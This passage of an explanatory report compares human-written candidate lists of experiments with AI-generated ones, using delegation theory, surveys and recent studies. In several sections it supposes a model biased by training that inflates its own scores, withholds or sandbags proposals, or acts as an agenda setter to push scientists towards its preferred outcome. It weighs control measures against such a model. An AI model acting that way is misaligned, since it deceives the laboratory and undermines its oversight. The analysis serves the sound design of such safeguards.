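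*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a short note, gives an example in which a principal does better by forbidding the project her agent prefers. Project A is always available and is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal. Project B is available 70% of the time and is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal. If the principal permits both, the agent always picks A and she gets 10. If she forbids A, she gets 100 whenever B is available, or 70 on average.

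A laboratory can apply this to an experiment it suspects a model of favouring. If the model shares the laboratory's preferences, permitting both projects yields 73 on average, so forbidding A loses 3. If the model is biased towards A, forbidding it gains 60. The ban is worthwhile if the probability of bias is above 3/63, or about 5%. The scientists need to suspect the right experiment, but they don't need to know exactly what the model's aims are.

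### How much a simple restriction keeps

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) calculates how much a principal loses by delegating a search to an agent. The agent draws n candidates independently from the same distribution and proposes one. Each candidate has a value x to the principal and a value y to the agent. The principal accepts the proposal only if x is above a threshold θ, and otherwise gets nothing. The paper compares her result with what she would get on average if she could see all n candidates and take the best.

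They prove that some threshold always secures at least half of this benchmark, however badly the agent's preferences conflict with hers. The argument is short if values vary continuously. Set θ so that the best of the n candidates exceeds it exactly half the time. The benchmark can't be more than

θ + the sum, over all candidates, of the average amount by which each exceeds θ.

Half the time, at least one candidate passes and the principal gets at least θ, which gives the principal half of the first term. When a particular candidate passes, there is at least an even chance that no other does, in which case the agent must propose that candidate. The principal therefore also gets at least half of the second term.

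The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's. It rises to about 74.5% for large n if she can also observe y and set a higher threshold for candidates that the agent likes more. These figures are for the worst case, and a laboratory will often do better. Suppose 20 experiments have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best is worth 0.95 on average. A model with unrelated preferences and a free choice picks one worth 0.5 on average. If the laboratory accepts only experiments worth more than 0.83, the average rises to 0.89, which is 94% of the benchmark.

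Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider a public list of options, which is closer to the fixed-list design. Everyone knows what each option would be worth, but the agent incurs a cost to find out whether it is feasible. The principal again keeps at least half of the attainable value, after search costs, by permitting only options above a threshold. Here the threshold applies to an option's value minus the ratio of its investigation cost to its probability of being feasible. An experiment worth 10 that costs 1 to investigate and has an even chance of being feasible scores 10 − 1/0.5 = 8.

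### Where the guarantee fails for a model with unknown aims

The guarantee of one half can still hold when a model's aims are unknown, because the threshold doesn't use y. The two higher figures can't be guaranteed in that case, since nobody can confirm that the model's preferences are unrelated to the laboratory's, or observe how much the model likes a proposal.

A more serious difficulty is that the laboratory, as the principal, has to know the value of whatever the model proposes. It usually learns what an experiment was worth only by running it. If it relies on the model's own score, a biased model can lift any entry over the threshold. Another source, such as a simple statistical model or a panel of scientists, could provide the score, but it may make the same errors or lack the information to catch them.

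The proof also assumes that no outcome is worse for the principal than her agent finding nothing. An experiment that breeds a dangerous strain is much worse than no experiment, and a threshold on scientific value does not prevent such experiments. If one accepted proposal in 100 did 10,000 units of damage that the check missed, the damage would average 100 units per accepted proposal, which could easily outweigh the benefits.

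The guarantee also requires that the agent do at least as well from an accepted proposal as from none. A model that training had biased towards the pump theory might do better, by the measure of its own goals, if nobody ran a decisive test. It could then propose nothing, or only experiments it expected the laboratory to reject, and the guarantee would be worthless. Scientists who wrote the list themselves can at least see the entries the model passed over and run one anyway.

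The threshold also depends on n, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing n matters more than knowing the proposal's value to the agent. With a fixed list, n is the number of entries. With open-ended generation, people may not know how many ideas the model considered. If the laboratory in the earlier example sets its threshold at 0.83 for 20 candidates but the model has considered only two, there is a 69% chance that neither passes.

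### The model as agenda setter

The classic analysis for the case where the model writes the list is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which concerns local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance.

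A laboratory could face the same choice over how much of its budget to spend on growing highly resistant bacteria. Suppose the scientists' ideal is 50%, they currently spend 20%, and training has left the model with a preference for 100%. The scientists dislike overshooting and undershooting equally. They will reject an offer of 100% because it is 50 points from their ideal, while current spending is only 30 points away. An offer of 80% is also 30 points away, so they are indifferent, and we assume they accept. (They would accept 79% even without that assumption.) The model has moved spending from 30 points below the scientists' ideal to 30 points above it, although they had the final say.

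The table compares this with other lists. Every list includes the current 20%.

| Who writes the list | Options besides 20% | Who picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 50% | Model | 50% |
| Model | 80% | Scientists | 80% |
| Model | 80%, 81%, … 89% | Scientists | 80% |
| Scientists | 50%, 100% | Model | 100% |

The first two lists both have two entries, but the scientists get their ideal only when they write the list. The third list has eleven entries, and the scientists do no better with it than with two. A model that only proposes experiments may therefore influence a laboratory more than a model that only picks them.

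The last row is an exception, and it shows that the two arrangements protect against different things. Scientists who let the model choose can end up with the worst entry on their own list, while those who make the choice themselves never accept anything they consider worse than the fallback. But this protection depends on their judgement, so they may accept a harmful proposal if they can't recognise what makes it harmful. A model choosing from their list can't pick a harmful experiment unless the list includes one.

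### What weakens an agenda setter

An agenda setter's power depends heavily on the fallback. With the same preferences, the scientists would accept 100% if they currently spent nothing, but no more than 60% if they currently spent 40%. Romer and Rosenthal point out an apparent paradox, that most voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without a vote, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means having no service. A laboratory can improve its own fallback by writing its best list before it asks a model for ideas. If that list already contains an option at 45%, the scientists won't accept a proposal from the model above 55%.

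Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences and that there is only one vote. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), covers uncertain turnout and sequences of elections. Uncertainty can lead a setter to make a more moderate offer. If the scientists' ideal is equally likely to be 40% or 50%, an offer of 80% passes half the time and leads to average spending of 50%, while an offer of 60% always passes. A model with access to a laboratory's papers and past decisions may face little of this uncertainty.

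If the scientists could amend the offer, they would change 80% to 50%, and the setter's power would disappear. They can do that with a budget because everyone knows that 50% is possible. With experiments, they can change a temperature or add a control, but they can't turn a poor proposal into a decisive experiment that they have never thought of. A rival model might propose that experiment if it doesn't have the same gaps as the first model.

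If a group of scientists votes on a model's proposals, the order of the votes also affects which experiment wins. Suppose one scientist ranks three experiments A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. The person who sets the order, called the agenda setter, can make any of the three win by changing it. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that many theorists have argued that the agenda setter is nearly a dictator if people vote sincerely and much weaker if they vote strategically. The article finds that the setter's influence grows again, even over strategic voters, when agendas can take all the forms that parliamentary practice allows.

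### When a list is really human-written

Whether a candidate list limits a model as delegation requires depends on who could have added entries and who could have excluded them. A list can look human-written without limiting the model in this way.

| How the list came about | Who could introduce an entry | Who could exclude one |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists compose every item | Scientists | Scientists |
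| Scientists set ranges and software expands them | Scientists, by setting the ranges | Scientists, and any program that prunes the list |
| Scientists copy in a chatbot's ideas | Scientists and the model | Scientists, and the model by not suggesting it |
| Scientists revise the list after seeing scores | Scientists, under the influence of the scores | Scientists, under the influence of the scores |

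When scientists write every item, the model has no direct influence on the list, but it may have an indirect one. If a scientist reads a model's summary of the literature before writing a protocol, the summary may determine which mechanisms the scientist considers.

A program that expands ranges by listing every combination doesn't choose what to include, and anyone can rerun it to confirm that nothing is missing. The scientists therefore still determine what is on the list, even if nobody has considered most of the entries individually. That changes if a predictive model prunes the list, because the model can then keep an experiment from the selector without ever scoring it.

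When scientists copy their list from a chatbot, the chatbot determines which experiments they consider. They can delete entries they dislike, but they can't tell from the list what was left out. If the same model then scores the list, it both proposes and chooses the experiments, and the scientists only remove entries in between. They could use a different model for scoring, though models trained on similar data may favour the same entries.

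Revision after scoring is harder to classify, because people write every entry but the model's scores influence what they write. Suppose that two of the 20 protocols concern a line of work that the scores favour. The scientists naturally write more of what scored well. If each revision doubles the odds that a given entry belongs to that line, the odds rise from 1:9 on the first list to 16:9 after four revisions, or about 13 of the 20 entries. If the scores were accurate, this is how the process should work. If they were biased, most of the list now reflects that bias. The scientists can reduce this influence by revising in response to experimental results, which the model doesn't control, or by having a colleague who hasn't seen the scores write part of each new list.

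### How often scientists take ideas from models

Surveys from 2025 suggest that most scientists did not yet rely on models for candidate experiments. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, used an automated interviewer to question 125 scientists. The scientists wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, but they mostly used it for reviewing literature, coding and writing. In 79% of the interviews, the main obstacle was distrust of the results. Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdworking platforms, so they may not be typical of laboratory scientists.

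A press release from a scientific publisher, *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025), similarly reports that researchers were less inclined to use general-purpose AI tools for generating hypotheses or designing studies, even though the share using AI at work had risen from 37% in 2024 to 58%. In a much smaller Austrian survey from April 2025, BMLUK's *How researchers use AI*, the 58 respondents also used AI much less for research questions and hypotheses than for language tasks.

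Some survey evidence points the other way. *Who Uses AI in Research, and for What?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at two large German organisations often used AI for "primary and creative tasks". *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, one of the institutes involved, lists testing ideas among the most common uses. The survey had 6,215 complete responses and dates from June 2024, so this use predates the other surveys. But a scientist who tests an idea on a chatbot may have come up with the idea herself, in which case she is using the model more to criticise ideas than to produce them.

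The evidence from 2026 is thinner. In a survey of 322 public-policy researchers described by PolicyViz (2026), 84% had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year and about a third used one daily, but these figures don't separate generating ideas from other uses. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that generating hypotheses in biology still depended on manual work. A Fortune (2026) article on the company's research partnerships describes scientists asking for help prioritising hypotheses they already have, because they want to run 100 experiments and have the resources for only 10. That is close to the fixed-list design, although the article predicts that models will later help generate the hypotheses too. Individual scientists already use models this way. Bryan Spring, who researches biophysics and cancer biology, uses Claude to "brainstorm ideas",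 among other things, according to Northeastern Global News.

None of these sources measures how many entries on actual candidate lists came from a model. They may also understate models' influence, because they treat reading the literature and generating hypotheses as separate activities. In Elsevier's survey, the most common use of AI tools was finding and summarising the latest research, a source of many ideas for experiments. A laboratory can track who wrote its own list by recording where each entry came from when somebody adds it, including any summary or score that prompted it. The origin will be much harder to reconstruct later, because a chatbot's suggestion and a scientist's own idea may look the same on the page.

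## What lists written by scientists leave out

A record of where each entry on a list came from can't identify the experiments nobody thought of. The *omission gap* of a list is the value of the best experiment not on it minus the value of the best one on it. If the gap is negative, the list already includes the best experiment, so scientists lose nothing by choosing from it.

### A missing experiment

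The bacteria laboratory's short list contains experiments A, B and C, and the best of them, A, has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. Suppose nobody in the laboratory has thought of another experiment, D (unrelated to the earlier treatment experiment with the same letter). D deletes the gene that the bacteria need to build the pumps, rather than blocking the pumps with a chemical. The bacteria then die with probability 0.99 if the pump theory is true and 0.01 if the enzyme theory is true. If the theories start at even odds, either result raises one of them to 99%, which leaves an entropy of 0.08 bits. D therefore has an expected information gain of 0.92 bits, and the omission cost is 0.92 − 0.53 = 0.39 bits.

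Better scoring can't recover this loss, because even a perfect predictor would lead the selector to A. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, splits the total loss from any limited search in the same way. For a candidate list,

best overall − chosen = (best listed − chosen) + (best overall − best listed).

If scoring errors led the selector to choose B, which is worth 0.03 bits, the laboratory would fall 0.89 bits short of D. Better scoring could recover 0.50 bits of that, the difference between A and B, but recovering the other 0.39 would require a better list. The equation always holds because it adds and subtracts the value of the best listed experiment.

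Shu also simulated searches for the lowest value among 101 options. Methods that stayed within their starting region ended about 3.2 units above the true minimum on average, whether they picked at random or improved step by step. Picking at random from all 101 options left a gap of only 0.15. The simulation makes a wider search look easier than it would be in a laboratory, because each search could try 45 of the options, and no laboratory can try nearly half of all possible experiments.

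A laboratory can make up the 0.39-bit loss by repeating A. Four runs of A have an expected gain of 0.92 bits, the same as one run of D, so leaving D off the list means running three extra experiments. This works only if the errors in the four runs are independent. If the chemical that blocks the pumps also weakens the enzyme, every run of A will be biased in the same direction. Repetition also doesn't help if the best listed experiment provides no information, as would be the case if the list contained only C.

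The scientists can't calculate the information lost by leaving experiments off a list without knowing what is missing, but they can set an upper limit. No experiment can yield more than the current uncertainty of 1 bit, so the loss here is at most 0.47 bits. This limit applies only to the theories under consideration, and an experiment that revealed a third mechanism could be worth far more.

### Chemists and their favourite reagents

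Leaving experiments off a list probably does more harm if scientists keep listing the same kinds of experiment. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, looked for such habits among chemists who make crystals from metal oxides and organic molecules called amines. A database of published crystal structures held 5,010 of this type, made with 415 different amines. Seventy of the amines (17%) appeared in 79% of these structures.

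The team tested whether popular amines work better by trying 55 amines, 27 of them popular and 28 rare or absent in the database. Major suppliers sold all of them, and the two groups did not differ significantly in price. For each amine, a program drew about ten reactions at random, varying the acidity and the amount of amine around values from the literature. After 548 reactions, 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) had produced at least one good crystal, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so the result doesn't show that unpopular amines are better, but it gives chemists little reason to avoid them.

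The laboratory's own notebooks showed a similar habit in choosing conditions. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all at pH 8, the value in the published precedent. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH and did somewhat better at higher values.

Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones. They tested the best model from each set on 110 new reactions with amines that were in neither training set. The model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, and the one trained on human choices 69%. The test somewhat favours the model trained on random reactions, because the new reactions were also random. But the two models disagreed about 23 reactions, and the model trained on human choices predicted failure every time. It was wrong about 16 of them.

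In a fixed-list design, adding an unusual experiment to the list may not be enough to get it run. A predictor trained on experiments that people chose may underrate the new entry, and then the selector won't choose it.

In a further test, the team ran 100 reactions that only one of the two models predicted would succeed. For six amines, all of these predictions came from the model trained on random data, and at least one reaction succeeded for each amine. For two other amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12 for the model trained on random data. Human choices were therefore a reasonable guide to some successful reactions, but they missed many others.

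Later work describes a similar problem elsewhere in chemistry. When chemists publish a new reaction, they list molecules on which it works. *Standardizing Substrate Selection* (Rana, Pflüger and colleagues, 2024) reports significant biases in these lists and proposes a program that maps molecules relevant to industry and picks a small, varied set for every new reaction. A 2026 review, *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, still counts selection bias among the main obstacles to using reaction data, because the records leave out failed attempts.

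### Genes that few people study

Biologists have a complete catalogue of human genes, but about 5% of the genes account for half of the publications. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) asked what distinguishes the genes that get attention. For each of 12,948 genes, they collected 430 measurable features, such as the gene's length and the amount of its product in cells. They then trained a program to predict the number of publications about a gene from these features.

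The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match, and using only 15 of the features still gave 0.61. Most of the 15 affect how easily older laboratory methods could detect or handle a gene. Adding data on how much had been published about related genes in animals and other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

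Some of this attention is deserved. The most-studied genes were three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in genome-wide studies, but they received about thirteen times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Adding 3,176 features that link genes to diseases also did little to improve predictions of how much the US National Institutes of Health spends on each gene, raising the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.73.

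Of the genes, 27% had never been the focus of a full publication. For 83% of these, databases already held information that could help in planning an experiment. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that the obstacles that once kept researchers from studying such genes no longer need to do so. At the rate they observed, studying every gene adequately would take at least another five decades.

A screen that covers the whole genome includes understudied genes, and they turn up among its hits. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 papers on CRISPR screens. Together, the screens had found 9,268 genes with an effect, but the papers' titles and abstracts named only 18. An abstract has room for only a few genes, but these 18 were significantly better studied than the hits as a whole. The same was true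 in three other kinds of genome-wide study. Papers that cited these studies mostly followed the same choices.

Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to get more citations than papers on famous ones, so fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify avoiding them. Richardson and colleagues found no significant difference, however, for papers that used genome-wide methods. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that, early in the pandemic, researchers were passing over genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease unless others had already studied them for different reasons. It was too early to tell how important the neglected genes were.

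A complete list for the first round of experiments doesn't guarantee a good list for the second. If a laboratory screens all 19,000 genes and a scientist then picks twenty for detailed experiments, most of the twenty may be familiar genes. The scientist can avoid this by starting from the full table of hits instead of from published summaries.

### Whole fields that play safe

A choice that is sensible for one laboratory may be wasteful when hundreds of others make it too. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modelled biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules and experiments as attempts to find the links between them. From millions of articles published over 30 years, they inferred that scientists mostly explore the neighbourhood of a few central, important molecules. In the model, this conservative strategy slowed discovery,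 especially in mature fields, where more risk and less repetition would have uncovered the network faster.

In *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, the science writer Philip Ball explains that efficiency here depends on how many experiments it takes to find a given share of the links now known. He adds that the preference for central molecules grew stronger over the years.

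Such a preference can waste effort. Suppose ten molecules form 45 pairs, and each experiment tests one pair. If laboratories coordinate to avoid repeating tests, they need 23 experiments to cover half the pairs. If they pick a pair at random for each experiment, they need about 32 on average. If nine-tenths of the experiments go to the nine pairs that include the most famous molecule, they need about 174, and will have tested each of those nine pairs about 17 times.

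James Evans, one of the researchers, told Inside Science that scientists find it hard to spread risk over a career. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), he suggests rewarding groups instead of individuals, or funding scientists without tying the money to one project. A single laboratory can't change these incentives, but it can spread risk across the experiments on its candidate list.

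Earlier and later research gives a more mixed picture. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) examined three decades of yeast research and found that scientists tend to study important subjects earlier, which suggests that their judgement has some value. It also found that a preference for familiar subjects slowed innovation. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) reports that scientists now change topics more often. This doesn't necessarily make a field more adventurous, since they may all be moving between the same popular topics.

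### Whether models would widen the lists

The neglected amines and genes were all in existing catalogues, so a laboratory can restore them to its list without using a model to suggest ideas. Jia and colleagues recommend listing every option, excluding those that are impossible, too expensive or unsafe, and drawing at random from the rest. Scientists still set the limits, but their habits no longer determine which permitted options are tested. This procedure can't produce experiment D, though, unless a person, or possibly a model, first suggests including gene deletion among the options.

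Whether models would do so more often than scientists depends partly on their training data. A language model trained on the literature has far more data on the popular genes than on the rest. The evidence on AI in science so far is discouraging in one respect. In a 2026 Nature paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI tools published more and were cited more than those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively.

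That finding covers AI tools of every kind, most of which do not propose experiments. A program that classifies images, for example, works best where there are already many images, so it may draw scientists towards well-studied topics without suggesting any experiments. The study is also observational, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The finding therefore does not show that asking a model for candidate experiments narrows a list by 5%, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's suggestions will correct human habits. The effect of those suggestions also depends on the quality of the models' ideas, which is a separate question.

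### A fixed library against generated theories

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) made the closest controlled comparison in *LLM-AutoSciLab*. They simulated enzyme reactions, each governed by a hidden equation, and asked several systems to find the equation from a limited number of experiments. In each experiment, a system chose seven settings, such as temperature, acidity and the concentrations of various substances, and observed the speed of the reaction.

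One system used a fixed library of mechanisms that people had written in advance. At each step it fitted every mechanism to the data and ran the experiment for which their predictions differed most. After its last experiment, it kept the best-fitting mechanism and passed the data to PySR, a program that searches for equations. The other system, LLM-AutoSciLab, had no library. A small language model wrote many possible equations, and a larger one, GPT-4o-mini, combined them into a main theory and some alternatives. The system then chose experiments to distinguish between these theories, and it could add new theories as results came in. Both systems had the same number of experiments.

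The table shows how often each system found an equation of the right form. The easy tasks used standard mechanisms, the medium ones combined them, and the hard ones used mechanisms outside the standard library.

| Tasks | Fixed library | Generated theories |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 56% |
| Medium | 19% | 22% |
| Hard | 0% | 43% |
| All | 32% | 35% |

The library did better than the generated theories when it contained the answer, as one would expect from a short list of good theories, but it failed completely on the hard tasks. The generated theories' overall lead of 3.5 percentage points therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A laboratory with mostly standard problems would do better with the library, at least by this measure. Kabra and colleagues also checked whether each equation gave accurate numbers, whatever its form. By that measure, the generated theories led even on the easy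 tasks, by 89% to 78%.

The evidence on the hard tasks is weaker than it looks. The results for generated theories are consistent with 57 tasks, 21 of them hard. The results for the fixed library can't come from the same set, but they are consistent with 38 tasks, only three of them hard (12 correct answers out of 38 give the published 31.6%). If so, the zero in the table means the library failed three hard tasks. A system that solved 43% of hard tasks would also fail three in a row about 19% of the time. The library's failure is still plausible, because its list did not include the right mechanisms and it had to rely on PySR to find them at the end.

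LLM-AutoSciLab may have had another advantage over the fixed library. Partway through a run, it could compare an equation with the true answer and keep that equation if it scored clearly better than the final one. Kabra and colleagues don't mention giving the fixed library the same help. No real laboratory could make this comparison.

On NewtonBench, a set of simulated physics problems with deliberately altered laws, the system found the right form of the law 11% of the time with a fixed library of theories and 68% of the time with generated theories. Choosing experiments without any theories and then running PySR succeeded 24% of the time. A library of wrong theories may therefore be worse than no library, because the system uses its experiments to decide between those theories.

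Letting language models propose theories beyond a fixed list was not enough by itself. Without the rest of the system, they found none of the enzyme equations, even when they could write and run code. They tended to use textbook formulas instead of testing which settings mattered. Kabra and colleagues warn that their full system may also inherit a preference for familiar mechanisms over new ones.

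Both systems in the enzyme test chose from the same ranges of the same seven settings. Neither could propose mutating the enzyme or measuring anything the simulation didn't report. The comparison therefore measures what is lost by leaving out theories, not experiments. Neither LLM-AutoSciLab nor the fixed-library system could have proposed an experiment like D.

### Omissions with good reasons

Scientists also leave experiments out on purpose. D requires gene editing, which may cost much more than adding a chemical to a culture. If D costs more than four runs of A, the laboratory can learn as much for less money by repeating A, so leaving D off the list was the right decision. A fair measure of the loss from omissions would subtract each experiment's expense and expected harm from its scientific value.

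*Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, a 2026 analysis of 66,000 experiments, reports that its chemists sometimes deliberately leave out a reagent that would perform better because it is expensive, hard to obtain in bulk or difficult to remove from the product. *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery* proposes algorithms for choosing experiments but advises scientists to check each suggestion against their equipment, funding and interests, which it says only people can currently weigh. Popularity can also reflect real merit. Jia and colleagues mention an additive for growing protein crystals that appears in 36% of database entries but has a true success rate of 59%, so researchers were, if anything, using it too little.

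Of the studies of human choice, the experiment by Jia and colleagues best separates habit from good judgement. They compared amines that were equally easy to buy and similar in price, and they measured success directly, so differences in cost or chemistry are unlikely to explain why chemists had ignored so many of them. They did not compare how hazardous the amines were or how useful the resulting crystals would be, so either could still explain some of the preference.

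The gene studies only partly separate practical reasons for leaving out a gene from habit. Stoeger and colleagues show that many neglected genes can now be studied, but information in a database doesn't make an experiment easy. Richardson and colleagues looked at genes that had already produced a result, so the difficulty of the first experiment can't explain why authors dropped them, though the difficulty of the next one might. Among the yes-or-no factors they tested, the best predictor of whether a paper highlighted a gene was whether a widely used catalogue offered a plasmid for it, a ready-made piece of DNA that makes further experiments easier. They suggest, cautiously, that such materials exist because many laboratories already work on the gene. If so, the practical obstacle to studying an unfamiliar gene exists only because earlier scientists avoided it, and a scientist who leaves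 it out for practical reasons is still following their habits.

The network model of Rzhetsky and colleagues can't make the separation because its measure of efficiency counts every experiment equally, however long it takes. The simulated enzymes can't either, because every choice of settings uses up one experiment and none is dangerous.

None of these studies measures how many dangerous experiments scientists leave off their lists, although this may be the most valuable kind of omission for the fixed-list design. A laboratory can collect some of this evidence by recording each experiment it considers and rejects, and why. Its scientists can reconsider the experiments they rejected as too expensive once prices fall, and they can show whoever reviews later proposals which ones they rejected as dangerous. The record will still miss experiments that nobody thought of.

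## How models generate candidate experiments themselves

A laboratory can have a model compose experiments that none of its scientists would think of. Bengio and colleagues chose this approach for Scientist AI because the possible experiments "cannot be practically enumerated". A protocol with ten decisions and ten options for each has ten billion versions, and scoring them all at a thousand per second would take almost four months.

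### The Scientist AI generator

The plan adds two neural networks to the predictor. The first, an estimator, takes a description of an experiment and outputs a quick estimate of its expected information gain. The second, the generator, learns to propose experiments that the estimator scores highly. The estimator's training examples come from simulation, without any laboratory work:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes a candidate experiment.
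2. Scientist AI draws a theory that is relevant to the experiment, choosing more probable theories more often.
3. It then draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that somebody runs the experiment.
4. It calculates two probabilities for that outcome, one assuming the theory and one averaged over all the theories. The logarithm of their ratio is the value that the estimator learns to predict.

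Suppose the candidate is experiment A, the pump-blocking chemical, and the two theories are equally likely. If the program draws the pump theory and the bacteria die, the value is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If they survive, it is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The bacteria die nine times out of ten under this theory, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. The enzyme theory gives the same average, so A's expected information gain is 0.53 bits. No single draw gives this value, but a network trained on many draws to minimise its squared error learns the average. It can then score similar experiments without a new simulation for each one.

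The generator is a GFlowNet, a type of network that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021 to produce varied candidates. It builds an object one piece at a time, for instance by choosing an organism, then a chemical, then a dose. Training adjusts the probabilities at each step until the chance of producing an object is proportional to its score. If A, B and C were the only possible experiments, with scores of 0.53, 0.03 and 0 bits, the generator would propose A about 95% of the time, B about 5% of the time, and C never. A selector would always return A. The generator's variety gives the laboratory several different ideas instead of many versions of one.

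But in a very large space, a generator that samples in proportion to the score can propose mostly poor experiments. Suppose a thousand experiments score 0.9 bits each and ten million score 0.001 bits each. The poor ones have a combined score of 10,000 and the good ones only 900, so the generator would propose a good one about 8% of the time. Squaring the scores before training would raise this to about 99%. Bengio and colleagues require only that an experiment's probability rise with its information gain, so their plan allows this adjustment.

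The more strongly the generator favours high scores, the more the optimizer's curse affects its proposals. The problem is worse than with a human-written list because training pushes the generator towards experiments that the estimator overrates, while a list includes them only by accident. A laboratory could catch some of the estimator's mistakes, but not the predictor's, by having the predictor calculate each proposal's score in full before anyone runs the experiment.

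Bengio and colleagues have only proposed the generator and report no results from a trained one. They cite existing research on its parts, including GFlowNets and neural networks that estimate information gain. They think that networks specialised in one field may be enough for most research, and that a more general Scientist AI could produce the data to train them. A generator trained only on enzyme chemistry would be less able to compose a dangerous virology experiment.

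The generator's score comes from the predictor's calculations, not from events in the laboratory, so training doesn't reward the generator for affecting the world. But an experiment is a plan of action, and Bengio and colleagues warn that asking their system for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. Sampling high-scoring plans might resemble maximising a reward, and a search for plans that meet both a difficult goal and a safety rule might produce plans that exploit a loophole in the rule. To counter these risks, they rely on queries about hypothetical worlds that the model's answers can't affect, and on a guardrail that screens the proposals.

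### Language models as question writers

A language model can already generate candidate experiments, since it can describe them in words, and a separate calculation can then score them. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *BED-LLM* on the game 20 Questions, in which the player asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. Each question serves as an experiment, and each possible solution as a theory.

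On every turn, the language model lists possible answers, aiming for at least 15. The program discards any that conflict with the replies so far and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then writes 15 candidate questions that should divide the remaining possibilities roughly in half, and estimates how likely each reply would be under each possibility. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain, then asks the question with the highest. A laboratory with a fixed list would follow the same cycle, except that here the model supplies the questions and the theories.

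The table shows how often the player found the answer, averaged over the published results for six language models on all three categories.

| How the program chose each question | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model asked a question directly | 30% |
| The model reasoned first, then asked | 40% |
| The model wrote candidates and picked one itself | 39% |
| The program picked the candidate with the least predictable reply | 58% |
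| The program picked the candidate with the highest expected information gain | 71% |
| The same, but without discarding possibilities that conflicted with earlier replies | 27% |

The third and fifth rows are the most useful comparison for a laboratory because the model wrote the candidates in the same way in both. The model won 39% of the games when it also chose among the candidates and 71% when the formula chose. A laboratory that lets a language model compose experiments therefore still has a good reason to keep the selector separate. But the formula takes longer. For the 100 animals, one model needed about two and a half hours with the formula, 45 minutes when it picked a question from the candidates itself, and 26 minutes when it asked directly.

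The last row shows that the formula makes results worse if the model's theories don't fit the evidence. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person was male and associated with civil rights, but its list of possible people still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. A program can remove such mistakes fairly easily in a guessing game, but it is harder to tell whether a theory about bacteria conflicts with noisy laboratory results.

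Choudhury and colleagues also compared two ways of asking the model for its probabilities. The better way was to give the model a possible answer to the puzzle and ask how likely each reply would be, which is how a predictor scores a fixed list. The other was to give it a reply and ask what the puzzle's answer would then be. This second method won only 42% of the games on average and took more than ten times as long. The models were overconfident about the puzzle's answer, often concentrating on a few famous names.

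No test varied the number of candidate questions, so the results don't show whether 150 would have been better than 15. The gain would probably be small in this game. A yes-or-no question can yield at most one bit of information, and one that splits 15 equally likely possibilities into seven and eight already yields 0.997 bits if the replies are certain. Choudhury and colleagues did vary the number of possibilities used to score five questions, and the questions ranked in the same order with ten possibilities as with 85.

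In a second task, the program asked five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films, choosing each from eight candidates. The formula again led to better recommendations, but by a smaller margin. In both tasks, people fixed the number of questions, their format and the subject. Within those limits, the model could write any question, but it could only ask questions, and another language model answered them. The results are good evidence for separating writing candidates from choosing between them. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can predict the result of a physical experiment that nobody has tried.

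### What models have proposed so far

In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum trained a neural network to read handwritten characters and let it generate images for a person to label. This early attempt failed because many of the images were blends of different characters that the person couldn't recognise. The network generated borderline cases, where a label would in theory have been most useful, but those cases had no right answer. Choosing from a pool of real examples avoids this problem.

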